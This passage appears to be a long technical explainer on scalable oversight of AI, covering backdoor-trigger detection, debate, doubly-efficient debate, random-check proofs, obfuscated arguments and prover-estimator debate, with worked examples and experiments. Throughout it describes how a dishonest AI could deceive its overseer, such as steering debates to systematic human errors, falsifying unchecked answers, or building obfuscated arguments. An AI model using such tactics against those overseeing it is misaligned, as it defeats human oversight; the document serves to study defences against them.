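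Even a reliable estimate would not protect the office from its supplier. The network might misbehave on only one in a trillion ordinary returns, but a tax evader who has bought the trigger can submit it every time, so the office still has to check each return as it arrives. ARC has proposed a way to do this, called mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag an input if the network's answer looked good for a different reason than usual. According to the same researcher, nobody has yet turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and ARC has mostly set it aside for now.

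## Long contracts: checking an AI's work with few human judgements

An overseer who wants to know whether a contract is sound has to ask lawyers, whose time is expensive, whereas the tax office can run its network as often as it likes. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) uses the example of an AI that drafts laws and contracts. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so every passage has to be right, and only human judgement can settle whether it is.

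Suppose A writes a contract with 10,000 clauses and a lawyer takes ten minutes to judge each one. Judging them all would take one lawyer about ten months and give B a single reward for training. B can get at most a few hundred judgements.

A faulty contract has a short negative certificate, the faulty clause, which a lawyer can confirm in ten minutes. There is no obvious way to prove a contract sound with fewer than 10,000 judgements. Plagiarism follows the same pattern, but the certificate is easier to find for contracts. A second AI that predicts lawyers' verdicts well can go through 10,000 clauses quickly, so it has a good chance of finding a fault that A won't reveal.

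*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) describes the usual model of such tasks. A checking procedure M puts questions to a human oracle O. B would trust the result of running M in full, but M has too many steps for that, so B needs a protocol that lets it skip most of them.

### Why IP = PSPACE does not cover human judgement

PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and it contains both NP and coNP. In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof that the questions with interactive proofs are exactly those in PSPACE, a theorem known as IP = PSPACE. Going through a contract clause by clause takes little memory, so the theorem seems to let A prove the result to B.

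Shamir's proof turns a computation into arithmetic. Suppose a contract has two optional clauses, and A claims to know how many of the four possible versions pass a test. Let a be 1 if the contract includes one of these clauses and 0 if it doesn't, and let b do the same for the other. If a version passes when it includes at least one of them, the formula

f(a, b) = a + b − ab

gives 1 for the three versions that pass and 0 for the version that fails.

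If A is honest, it claims that three versions pass and sends B the formula g(a) = f(a, 0) + f(a, 1), which simplifies to a + 1. B confirms that g(0) + g(1) = 3. If A lies and claims that four pass, it has to send a different formula, such as 2a + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4. B then sets a to a random number, say 38. The false formula gives 77, but f(38, 0) + f(38, 1) is 39, so B has caught the lie. Almost any other number would have worked too, because two different straight lines meet at most once.

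B could easily have counted four versions. But a contract with a hundred optional clauses has 2¹⁰⁰ versions, and the same method needs only about a hundred rounds.

The method requires B to work out f at a = 38, which B can do because it knows the formula. Suppose instead that a version passes if a lawyer would sign it. A lawyer can judge the four real versions, but a = 38 doesn't describe any contract, so B has nothing to show the lawyer. The proof doesn't work with an oracle like the lawyer, which provides only answers, because it needs the inner structure of the test.

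Shamir's proof therefore does not relativize, meaning that it stops working when the computation can call an arbitrary oracle. The theorem itself is false for some oracles, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, so a better proof wouldn't help. The hotel porter, who will say only whether a given room is occupied, is an example of such an oracle. If one room has a guest and A claims that the hotel is empty, A can send the same messages an honest agent would send about an empty hotel. B can expose the lie only by asking about the right room, and with 10,000 rooms and 300 questions, B has a 3% chance of finding it. B has the same problem when checking a contract that has one bad clause.

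### Narrowing a dispute to one clause

In the hotel, a second prover who wanted to prove A wrong could name the room. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, build a general method on this idea. Two AIs play a zero-sum game in which they give answers to a question and take turns making short statements, and a judge then decides which of them won.

Suppose a contract passes if it has no more than 50 ambiguous clauses. A claims there are 38, but there are 61. The opponent disputes this, so A has to say how many are in each half of the contract. If A says 20 and 18, at least one number must be wrong, because otherwise the total would be right. The opponent picks a half with a wrong number, and A has to divide that half in the same way. After at most 14 rounds, the dispute has narrowed to a single clause, and one lawyer reads it.

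B only has to add some numbers and ask for one judgement. Since the question is about a real clause, it doesn't matter how the lawyer reaches a verdict, so this method does relativize.

Irving and colleagues prove that debate can settle every question in PSPACE. For any such question there is a fast judging program H for which the answer to the question q is "yes" exactly when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

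In words, the debater arguing for "yes" can open with a statement x₀ such that, whatever the opponent replies, it can make another statement that keeps it able to win, and so on until the debate ends. The judge can settle only questions in P with no statements, and those in NP with one, which serves as a certificate. Each further statement may let the judge settle more questions, and a polynomial number of statements is enough for all of PSPACE.

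A debate can be short because it follows one line of argument instead of covering them all. In one of Irving and colleagues' examples, a person asks where to go on holiday. One AI suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If both sides choose their best arguments, the outcome of the exchange is evidence about all the arguments they could have used.

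### Honest debaters with limited computing power

The 2018 theorem puts no limit on how much the honest debater must compute. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers have at most 400 bits. A debate could reduce this to testing a single number by halving the range 400 times, but an honest debater would need to know the true counts at each step. The best counting method known when Irving and colleagues wrote takes about 2²⁰⁰ steps.

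Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore define doubly-efficient debate, in which the honest debater needs little more computation than M but must win even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power. B must do far less work and may consult people only a few times.

In their simplest protocol, A writes out the whole run of M, with every question and answer. The opponent points to one step it considers wrong. B reads only that step and the earlier entries it depends on, and asks a lawyer if the step was a human judgement. If A's result is false, at least one step must be wrong, and an honest opponent can find it by running M itself. If A followed M correctly, any accusation fails. The protocol relies on cross-examination, which lets B question separate copies of a debater and read selected parts of what it wrote.

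Another version does not use cross-examination. A reports what M's memory contains halfway through the run, the opponent picks the half it disputes, and they repeat this on that half until one step remains. The table gives the resources required, up to constant factors, where T is the number of steps M takes, S is the memory it uses and l is the length of a question to the oracle.

| Protocol | Honest debater's time | B's time | Human judgements |
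|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | T log T | S log T | Constant |
| Cross-examination | T log T | l log T | Constant |
| Cross-examination with answers that vary at random | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

K measures how sensitive M is to small changes in the answers. When the answers are fixed, B needs at most one judgement, whether the contract has 100 clauses or 10 million. But if a clause depends on definitions scattered over 200 pages, the lawyer has to read them all to make that judgement.

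The work required is the same if A also has to choose the solution. For example, A might propose a contract and attach a long argument that it meets the client's needs. B can check the argument with one human judgement too, as long as people could have verified it by studying all of it.

During training, the debaters rely on their own predictions of what lawyers would say, and B sends only its own questions to real lawyers. After training, B doesn't consult a lawyer. The system accepts A's answer unless the opponent objects. This saves a lot of human time, but if the opponent misses a fault, nobody else will notice it.

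### When lawyers disagree

Different lawyers may give different answers to the same question, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also treat O as random. For each judgement, A must state the probability that a randomly chosen person would say "yes". Each debater supplies a random number, and the two numbers together determine the answer M uses, so neither debater can control it. If the opponent thinks A's probability is wrong, it can stop the debate. B then asks a sample of people the question and compares their answers with A's figure.

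In their example, A reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn. A leaves out one study and predicts that three-quarters of people would see a clear flaw in the study's methods. If the opponent objects, B asks a sample of people about the flaw, and A wins if the share who see it is close enough to three-quarters.

This works only if small errors in these probabilities don't add up to a large error in the result. M is K-Lipschitz if changing the probability of every answer by at most δ changes the probability of M's result by at most about Kδ. If M picks a clause at random and outputs one lawyer's verdict on it, K is 1. If M outputs whether the number of "yes" answers is odd, K can be as large as the number of answers, because changing any one answer reverses the result.

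A contract in which every clause has to pass is just as sensitive. Suppose every lawyer would approve each of its 10,000 clauses. If the approval rate for each clause fell to 99.99%, the chance that all of them would pass would fall to 37%. K is therefore about 10,000, and K² is about 100 million, far more judgements than reading the whole contract would take. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that their protocol saves work only when K is much smaller than the square root of T.

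Even when K is 1, the "constant" number of judgements is huge. In the published protocol, B has to test A's probability to within 1/600, which takes a sample of about 20 million people by the protocol's formula. The constants are probably far from the best possible, and the team's computer-checked version of the proof uses different ones. The theorem describes how the work required grows with the size of the task, but B can't use it to plan how much work a particular task will take.

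B can often avoid this problem by letting a panel decide. If 21 lawyers each judge a clause correctly 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong about once in 700,000 cases. B can then treat the panel's verdict as fixed and use the simpler protocol, which needs a panel only for the disputed clause. This takes 21 judgements, or three and a half hours of lawyers' time. But a panel doesn't help when most lawyers would make the same mistake.

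### One prover and random checks

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) examines whether B can manage without an opponent. In general, it can't. A succinct argument is a short proof that has to withstand only cheats with feasible computing power. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2025) proves that, in a model where everyone can query a random function, no succinct argument can verify all computations that query it. Chen and colleagues explain that if the result depends on every answer being right, B has to check every answer.

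They avoid this by requiring that the result not depend on every answer. Suppose M asks ℓ questions. M is ε-robust if changing up to εℓ of the answers never changes its result, whatever the input. Some questions may depend on earlier answers, so we recompute the later questions after each change. The total number of changes must still be at most εℓ.

Their most practical protocol for such an M has four steps.

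1. A runs M and lists all ℓ questions and answers.
2. A sends B a fingerprint of the list, computed with a cryptographic hash function. A can't feasibly find a different list with the same fingerprint.
3. A proves that M accepts the contract if the answers on the list are right. Apart from the human answers, M is ordinary code, so A can use a standard cryptographic proof, and B doesn't have to read the list.
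4. B picks entries at random. A reveals them and shows that they match the fingerprint, and B puts the same questions to people.

A has to send the fingerprint before it learns which entries B will check. Otherwise it could fill in those entries honestly and falsify the rest.

Suppose M asks 10,000 questions and ε is 1%, so that 100 wrong answers can't change the result. To get a false result past B, A has to falsify more than 100 answers. If B checks 300 at random, the chance of missing them all is at most about

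0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049,

or 5%. The 300 checks take 50 hours instead of ten months. Chen and colleagues' protocol uses 2/ε checks, which is 200 here and leaves a 13% chance of missing the errors. About 1,400 checks would bring it below one in a million.

These figures depend on ε but hardly at all on the contract's length. With a million questions, 300 checks would give nearly the same protection, but only if M could tolerate 10,000 wrong answers.

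Chen and colleagues also give protocols that hold against a cheat with unlimited computing power, and one for a different kind of oracle. A false claim passes the first two protocols in the table with probability at most 2^(−σ). D is the length of the longest chain of dependent steps in M, and d is the number of levels of questions, where each level may depend on answers from earlier ones. The table leaves out constant and logarithmic factors, except for the log n in the last row, where n is the length of the input.

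| What M or the oracle must satisfy | Queries by B | Rounds | Which cheats it withstands |
|---|---|---|---|
| M is ε-robust, and no question depends on an earlier answer | σ/ε | D | Any |
| M is ε-robust | σd/ε | dD | Any |
| M is ε-robust | 1/ε | Constant | Those with feasible computing power |
| The oracle is a low-degree polynomial | 1 | log n | Those with feasible computing power |

Protecting against cheats with unlimited computing power also takes B more computing time, which grows with εℓD. As far as anyone knows, an AI with feasible computing power can't break the hash function, so the protocol that relies on it is probably good enough for B.

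### Is a contract robust?

Chen and colleagues open with the example of the contract, but it meets their condition only if B can tolerate some bad clauses. If every clause has to be right, one bad clause changes the verdict, so M isn't 1%-robust.

They suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, for instance by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects B against careless lawyers, but not against a dishonest A. If five lawyers judge each clause, M uses 50,000 answers, and A can still change the verdict by falsifying three answers about one clause. Those three are 0.006% of the total, so B would need to check tens of thousands of answers to have a good chance of finding one of them.

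Random checks work better when faults are spread out. Suppose a contract passes if at least 9,000 clauses are clear, but only 8,850 are. A has to falsify 150 answers to make it pass, and 300 random checks will miss all of them about 1% of the time. If 8,999 are clear, A needs only one false answer and B will probably miss it, but the contract is almost good enough to pass anyway. Strictly, this rule isn't robust either, because the definition covers every possible contract, including those just below the threshold. B gets the full guarantee only if such contracts don't occur.

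B may not need a guarantee to train A well, because it can follow Saunders's rule and raise the penalty as detection becomes rarer. With 300 checks, B catches a single bad clause 3% of the time, so a penalty about 33 times the gain is enough to deter a cheat that understands the odds. Such a penalty is much more practical than the ones for plagiarism, provided that lawyers very rarely condemn a good clause by mistake.

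### An oracle that answers questions between its entries

The protocol for low-degree oracles doesn't need M to be robust. It uses the same fact as the example with the two optional clauses, that two different low-degree formulas agree at very few points.

The oracle has to be a polynomial that B can query at any point, including points that don't stand for real questions. A database can meet this condition. For example, if a database has 5 in position 0 and 9 in position 1, the formula 5 + 4a gives both entries, and it also gives 157 at a = 38, which is not a position in the database. A database with about a million entries needs a formula with 20 variables, one for each binary digit of the position, and its degree is at most 20.

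A encodes all its questions in one polynomial, G, so that G(1) is question 1, G(2) is question 2, and so on. It encodes the answers in a second polynomial, F. If the answers are right, F(z) equals O(G(z)) for every z. A sends B fingerprints of both polynomials and proves that M accepts the input with these questions and answers. B then picks a random point u, has A reveal G(u) and F(u), and uses one query to check that F(u) = O(G(u)).

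If even one answer is false, F and O(G) are different polynomials. With 10,000 questions and an oracle of degree 20, they can agree at no more than 200,000 points. B chooses a point from at least 2¹²⁸, so A's chance of escaping detection is less than one in 10³³, not counting the chance of breaking the cryptography.

This brings back the difficulty with IP = PSPACE for human judgement, because nobody can ask a lawyer about a point between two clauses. Chen and colleagues see the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn, but with a model of a lawyer's verdicts, B would get the model's output instead of the lawyer's judgement.

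### What this means for original essays

Chen and colleagues don't apply their conditions to plagiarism, so the following is an inference from their definitions and not a published result.

Suppose M asks a person, for each of a million books, whether an essay copies that book, and accepts the essay as original if every answer is "no". One "yes" changes the result, so M is robust only if ε is below one in a million. B would then need about two million random checks, twice as many as it would take to check every book. If the essay copied one book, 300 checks would find it 0.03% of the time. Asking several readers about each book doesn't help, for the same reason as with the contract.

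B could make the test robust by accepting essays that copy up to 1% of the library, but then an essay that copies one book would pass, which is what B wants to prevent.

The low-degree protocol is more promising if B can define copying formally. For example, B might count an essay as copied if it contains a 50-word passage from a book with no more than five words changed. M would then be a program that reads a database, and A could prove that M had found no match. B would need only one query, however many books M had searched.

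That query has to take little computation. Computing a value between the entries generally takes a pass through the whole database, which for the 4.6 trillion tokens behind the OLMo models would take over an hour at a billion entries a second. If B only wants to find exact phrases, a sorted index is much faster. The protocol would save B work only if the formal definition made the search much slower than a single pass, or if a trusted library could answer such queries quickly. A would also have to prove a computation that covers the whole library, which would probably take far more work than the search itself. Neither the protocol nor the search covers copied ideas, which B can't define formally.

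### One AI or two

Chen and colleagues give three reasons to avoid debate: the two AIs need the right incentives, they need equal ability, and one of them has to be truthful. The last concerns them most. Irving and colleagues base their case for debate on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and they accept that only experiments can show whether this holds in a given setting.

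The objection about equal ability is weaker against Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocols. In their protocols, an honest debater that can run M and predict human verdicts accurately wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. For a contract, the honest debater must be able to recognise a bad clause when it reads one.

Truthfulness is harder to guarantee. The rules reward an opponent for naming a real fault, but training may not produce an AI that makes full use of those rules. It won't challenge a fault that it never learned to look for. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, lists what debate still needs, including assurance that training explores enough, good human input, and a solution to obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments with no step that either side can feasibly show to be wrong.

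Human error is a particular problem in debate, because a dishonest debater can choose where the dispute ends. If lawyers consistently misjudge ten of the 10,000 clauses, the dishonest debater can steer the debate to one of those and win. Irving identifies such systematic errors as a weak point and looks for ways to limit the damage. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work when the oracle answers some questions wrongly. A 1%-robust M would reach the same result despite those ten errors, because it tolerates up to a hundred.

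The single-prover protocols don't depend on another AI's honesty or skill. B has to trust only the mathematics, its own random choices and, for the more efficient protocols, the cryptography. B also has to know that the task is robust or that the oracle has the structure the protocol requires. Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on a few of their answers means little. But the right verdict on a contract can depend on one clause that could ruin the company, even if lawyers find that clause hard to judge. Chen and colleagues have not tested their protocols in practice, and they leave open which real oversight tasks are robust enough.

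For most contracts, B would do best to combine the two methods. An opponent can look for the single ruinous clause that random checks would miss 97% of the time. The 300 random checks protect B against widespread faults even if the opponent is incompetent or dishonest. Together the two methods require about 301 judgements, or 321 if a panel settles the disputed clause.

Both methods require B to have M, a procedure whose result people would trust if they had the resources to run it. Chen and colleagues list as an open problem how B could verify tasks when nobody can write such a procedure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also assume that people could in principle check all of A's reasoning step by step. But a more powerful AI may reach conclusions through reasoning far too long for anyone to write out.

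## A number claimed to be prime: arguments whose error nobody can find

When an argument is too long to write out, two debaters can examine it by splitting it into parts and following one part at a time. In the dispute over ambiguous clauses, this worked because the opponent could count the clauses itself, so it always knew which half of the contract A had miscounted. But an opponent can be certain that an argument is wrong without knowing which part is wrong.

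Suppose A claims that x, a 617-digit product of two large primes, is prime. A number that isn't prime has a factor between 2 and its square root, so A splits the range from 2 to the square root of x into ten intervals and asserts of each that it contains no factor of x. The range contains exactly one factor, the smaller prime, so nine assertions are true and one is false.

The opponent can quickly show that A's claim is false. If x were an odd prime, dividing 2ˣ⁻¹ by x would leave a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91, for example, leaves 64, so 91 isn't prime, although this calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 7 and 13. The Miller–Rabin test, a more reliable version of the same idea, works easily on 617-digit numbers.

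But the debate requires the opponent to point to a false assertion. A then splits the interval it covers into ten smaller ones, and they continue until one number remains and the judge divides x by it. To choose correctly every time, the opponent would have to find the factor, and nobody knows a feasible way to do that for numbers of this size. If it guesses, it has a one in ten chance of being right in each of about 308 rounds, so A will practically always win, even though both sides know its claim is false.

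This is an obfuscated argument, a false argument split into steps so that neither side can feasibly find the false step. In the copied essay and hidden message cases, A had proof of its own wrongdoing. Here A doesn't need to know the factor, so even an overseer who knew everything A knows couldn't identify the false interval.

Barnes and Christiano, who give this example in *Debate update* (2020), don't think it would defeat debate in practice. The opponent could argue that the test is reliable because a certain lemma is true and implies that the test never classifies a prime as composite. A could reply that one of these two steps is wrong without knowing which. But the opponent could probably convince the judge that checking a proof about the test is much easier than factoring x, so A's failure to find an error in the proof is stronger evidence than a failure to factor x.

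### Debates between people

Barnes and Christiano found less artificial cases when they had people debate physics problems. They chose judges who had answered all five critical reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics question wrong. They had already changed the rules to stop several dishonest tactics. For example, some debaters used an ambiguous phrase and later picked whichever meaning suited them. Under the new rules, the opponent could ask a teammate of that debater, who had seen only the earlier part of the debate, what the phrase meant.

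None of the changes stopped obfuscated arguments. To build one for a false claim F, a debater can pick a related statement P that both sides consider about 50% likely, and then assert two things:

- P is true.
- If P is true, then F is true.

Since F is false, exactly one of these assertions is false, but the opponent can't tell which one without knowing whether P is true. The debater can split each assertion again the same way, using new statements, to get four assertions, one of which is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, and still only one is false.

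The judge cannot reliably recognise such arguments by their length, because honest arguments in the same debates were long too. Barnes and Christiano published two honest arguments for comparison, and each already had 20 to 30 parts when the debaters had expanded less than half of it. To favour the honest side at the end of a branch, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a small point of physics, and Barnes and Christiano consider that unreasonable to expect.

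An expert's reasons for believing something may also be of little use in a debate. A physicist may know from experience that one approach to a problem works and another gets messy, but be unable to turn that experience into steps a layperson could check.

Barnes and Christiano write that debaters could often build such arguments and that, as far as they could tell, this was possible for every physics question they studied. They don't report how often it happened. When a reader asked in the comments whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the reply was that nobody had tested this systematically. Their account shows that people can produce such arguments in ordinary language, but not how often trained AIs would do so.

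They conclude that B can trust an argument only if a random search would find a flaw if there were one. The argument must therefore be either small or robust enough that only many flaws would make its conclusion wrong. Debaters with feasible computing power can thus establish only answers to problems in MA, a version of NP in which the checker may toss coins. The original hope was to cover all of PSPACE.

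Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making A write out every step. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a version of the steps that a person could judge can be too long for the AI to produce, even when the AI's own computation is short.

### Making the prover find the error

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) changes which side has to find an error. A becomes the prover and splits the claim into subclaims. The opponent becomes the estimator and only has to give a probability for each subclaim. The prover then has to find a wrong probability and say whether it is too high or too low.

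Suppose each split produces q subclaims and the debate lasts for d splits. The debate then runs as follows.

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is "yes".
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, about right or too low. It then splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every possible combination of true and false subclaims.
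4. A trusted program draws one combination at random, using those probabilities, and works out whether the current claim would then be true. The prover gains or loses reward depending on whether the result differs from the earlier probability in the direction it named.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4.
6. After d splits, the prover says once more whether the probability is too high or too low, and a person judges the remaining subclaim.

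The prover's reward in each round is

s × (v − p) / ρᵏ,

where p is the estimator's earlier probability, v is 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if it doesn't, and k is the number of splits still to come, counting the current one. The prover sets s to 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The number ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to small errors. The prover also gets 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ at the start if its answer matches a random "yes" or "no" drawn with the estimator's first probability. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

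Suppose the debate about the 617-digit number has a single split into ten intervals. The estimator runs the Miller–Rabin test, so it gives "x is prime" a probability of 0. The test doesn't reveal where the factor is, so the estimator assigns a probability of 1/10 to its being in each interval. Each of A's ten assertions therefore has a probability of 0.9.

These probabilities agree with the first one, because x has a factor in all ten cases. The prover gains nothing in step 4. Suppose it then picks an interval and says that 0.9 is too low. If it has no idea where the factor is, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the rest of the time, so its average gain is zero. The average is also zero if it says "too high". The estimator has kept the prover from profiting on average from the false claim, without finding the factor.

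The estimator could give one answer early in the debate and a different one later. If it denies a true claim but then gives accurate probabilities for the subclaims, the prover can point to the inconsistency in step 4. The rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round so that what the prover gains by doing this outweighs anything it lost earlier. If the estimator never corrects itself, the human verdict exposes the error in the last round, where the reward is largest.

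### Completeness, soundness and cost

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. For completeness, the prover must be able to answer every subclaim it raises, and every split it uses must be ρ-stable, which means roughly that small errors in the subclaims have only a limited effect on the conclusion. An honest prover then has an average payoff of at least

1/ρᵈ⁺¹

against any estimator, however much computing power the estimator has. If each of these two conditions fails on at most a fraction γ of questions, the guarantee holds on at least 1 − 2γ of them.

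For soundness, they show that for every prover there is an estimator that holds the prover's average payoff, over all questions, to at most

Pr[the prover's answer is correct]/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η.

Here η is a margin that can be made as small as desired if the estimator does more computation. Soundness doesn't require stability or a prover that knows the answers to its subclaims, so a dishonest prover can't evade the check by choosing a split that is unstable or that nobody can settle.

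The estimator can be this good because it is allowed to use the prover. If the prover can detect that some of the probabilities are too low, the estimator can use the prover to detect this too and raise them. In the proof, the estimator starts by treating all combinations of answers as equally likely and corrects its probabilities whenever the prover could exploit an error. After a limited number of corrections, the prover has no errors left to exploit.

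However, nobody could carry out this procedure, because each correction requires the true answers. The theorem proves that a suitable estimator of limited size exists, but not that training will find it. The estimator also depends on the prover, so the prover has to commit to its strategy first. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover.

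If n is the length of the question, the estimator's size is at most about

q × 2³q × n × d² / η²

up to a constant factor, where 2³q means 2 to the power 3q. A whole debate takes about d times as many calls to the prover. The power of 2 appears because the estimator has to keep a probability for every combination of answers. With q = 10 it is about a billion, so q has to stay small.

The margin η also has to be much smaller than 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, or a dishonest prover could do as well as an honest one. Suppose ρ = 4 and d = 4, and η is 1% of 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, or about 1 in 100,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' second theorem then implies that a prover that commits to its strategy first will be right on more than 95% of questions, once neither side can gain noticeably by changing its strategy. But both completeness conditions have to hold on all but about one question in 100,000. With q = 10, the size formula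 gives about 10²⁰ before multiplying by n and d². This is an upper limit from a proof, and a practical estimator might be far smaller.

These results are from the July 2026 version, which corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. The earlier definition of stability used the probability of each subclaim given the answers to others (its conditional probability), while the corrected definition uses the probability of each subclaim on its own (its marginal probability). The last three of the paper's six authors found and fixed the mistake.

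An assertion's probability on its own can differ greatly from its probability given the earlier assertions. If exactly one of ten intervals contains a factor, and each interval is equally likely to be the one, then each assertion that an interval contains no factor is 90% likely on its own. But once you know that the first nine intervals contain no factor, the tenth must contain one, so the tenth assertion has a probability of 0.

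### Stable and unstable arguments

A split is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. This must hold even if the errors are coordinated to do as much damage as possible.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that most studies of a drug show that it works. Suppose 400 of 600 studies support the drug. About 100 of those 400 would have to be flawed to overturn the majority. An estimator can deny the claim while keeping each study's chance of being flawed as low as possible by supposing that a random 100 of the 400 are flawed. It must then assign each of the 400 a 1/4 chance of being flawed. The conclusion changes with probability 1, which is 4 times 1/4, so ρ = 4.

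If the claim is true, this makes the estimator's error easy to expose. The prover can pick any of the 400 studies, say that the estimator's 75% is too low, and gain 0.25 if the study holds up. In the proof, the estimator couldn't handle 600 studies in a single split, because it would need a probability for each of 2⁶⁰⁰ combinations. The prover would have to divide the studies into small groups.

A claim that all q parts hold is much more sensitive, with ρ equal to q. The estimator can deny the claim by supposing that one part, chosen at random, fails. Each part then fails with probability only 1/q, but the conclusion fails with probability 1, which is q times as large, so ρ is at least q. It can't be larger than q, because if each part fails with probability at most ε, the chance that any of them fails is at most qε.

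Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't calculate what this means for a claim split d times, so the following is an inference from their theorem. The full argument has N = qᵈ smallest parts. Putting ρ = q into the completeness guarantee gives a payoff of

1/qᵈ⁺¹ = 1/(qN).

The table compares this with a claim whose ρ is 4 at every split. In both cases the prover splits four times, into ten parts each time, so N is 10,000.

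| | ρ = 4 at every split | Every part must hold, so ρ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest doubt about a part that lets the estimator deny the claim, after one split | 1/4 | 1/10 |
| The same after four splits | 1/256 | 1/10,000 |
| Payoff guaranteed to an honest prover | 1/1,024 | 1/100,000 |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that training needs about ρᵈ debates before it gets a useful signal. With ρ = 4, this is 256 debates, far fewer than the 10,000 parts. With ρ = q, it is N debates, as many as there are parts, so there is no saving.

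### Whether another protocol could do better

In October 2026, four of the same researchers published a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). The prover splits a claim into subclaims and states which are true. The opponent either shows that the split is more sensitive than the agreed ρ, in which case the prover loses, or picks a subclaim at random for the next round.

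To choose at random, the opponent gives each subclaim a weight, such that any set of errors large enough to change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. In the drug example, at least about 100 of the 400 favourable studies must be wrong if the claim is false, so the opponent can give each one a weight of 1/100, for a total of 4. If it picks studies in proportion to their weights, it has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking one that the prover has misreported. In general, the smallest possible total weight equals ρ, so the opponent has at least a 1/ρ chance per round and at least a 1/ρᵈ chance over the whole debate. Repeating the debate raises the chance of catching a lie as high as B needs.

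The opponent needs to know only how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, not which of them are false. On every individual question, honesty is the best strategy for each side, whatever the other does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' guarantee holds only on average over many questions, and the estimator has to adapt to the prover.

The new protocol works for the same claims as the old one, and Li and colleagues prove that no protocol that uses human judgement only by asking for verdicts can do better. If a claim is split d times, each split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and all the smallest parts are different, a checker that is right with probability at least 99% needs at least 0.98 × ρᵈ verdicts. That is 251 verdicts for four splits with ρ = 4, and 9,800 for a claim with 10,000 parts that must all hold.

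Li and colleagues count the opponent's predictions of human verdicts towards this total, so the limit doesn't contradict the result for contracts. An AI opponent can go through all 10,000 clauses of a contract before a lawyer judges one, but it can't go through 10³⁰⁸ possible factors.

The limit is also consistent with the existence of fast tests for primes. Trying each number in turn as a divisor of x would take far too long, but the Miller–Rabin test is fast because it uses the structure of arithmetic. Nobody has access to a comparable structure in human judgement.

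### True claims that the protocol rejects

Prover-estimator debate rejects a true claim if every argument the prover can find for it is long and depends on nearly every part being right. Examples are the claims that an essay is original and that every clause of a contract is sound. With very long contracts, the prover's reward becomes too small to train on.

Close votes can have the same problem. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the prover says that 50 out of 99 papers support a claim. A single mistake among the 50 would reverse the majority, so ρ is 50. The opponent can then win by objecting that the argument is too sensitive, even if the claim is true.

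A prover may still be able to defend a true claim when one argument for it is unstable. If x is prime, the argument from intervals won't help, but the prover can show the result of a fast primality test. Likewise, if the prover claims that a contract is unsound and can name the faulty clause, that clause can be its only subclaim, and ρ is 1. A negative certificate makes a good argument in this protocol when the prover has one, but universal claims need a shortcut that avoids checking every part.

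Suppose B uses the protocol with ρ set to 4 for a claim that all 10,000 parts hold. If the claim is true, the estimator can limit the prover's average payoff to 1/10,000 by giving each part a 1/10,000 probability of being false. If one part is false and nobody can find it, the same probabilities limit the average payoff to 0. The difference is so small that B can hardly distinguish the true claim from the false one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider it necessary to reject both, because accepting such arguments would also mean accepting obfuscated ones.

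They call this the safe error. Without stability, an honest prover may go unrewarded, but a dishonest one still can't win on average against the right estimator. B loses some useful answers but doesn't train the agent to deceive it. Like Chen and colleagues, they also distrust conclusions that depend on every judgement being right.

The error is safe only if B treats a rejection as no answer, because a contract may be sound even if the prover can't establish that it is.

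Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that most important claims can either be proved exactly, as in mathematics, or supported by plenty of overlapping evidence, as in science. B could then check the first kind with Lean and the second with prover-estimator debate, but the claim that an essay is original fits neither kind.

### Experiments with the protocol

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on a version of the protocol from the 2025 preprint, using questions about long reading passages. They describe their work as the first complete test of the protocol. Larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge. Guan and Hou updated the estimator in every round of training to make its probabilities match the judge's verdicts, and updated the prover every fifth round.

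Neither model learned much. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its prover's average reward was mostly negative. In a sample debate between the 3-billion-parameter models, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 throughout. Training the 8-billion-parameter model for 120 rounds took four days and brought no steady improvement.

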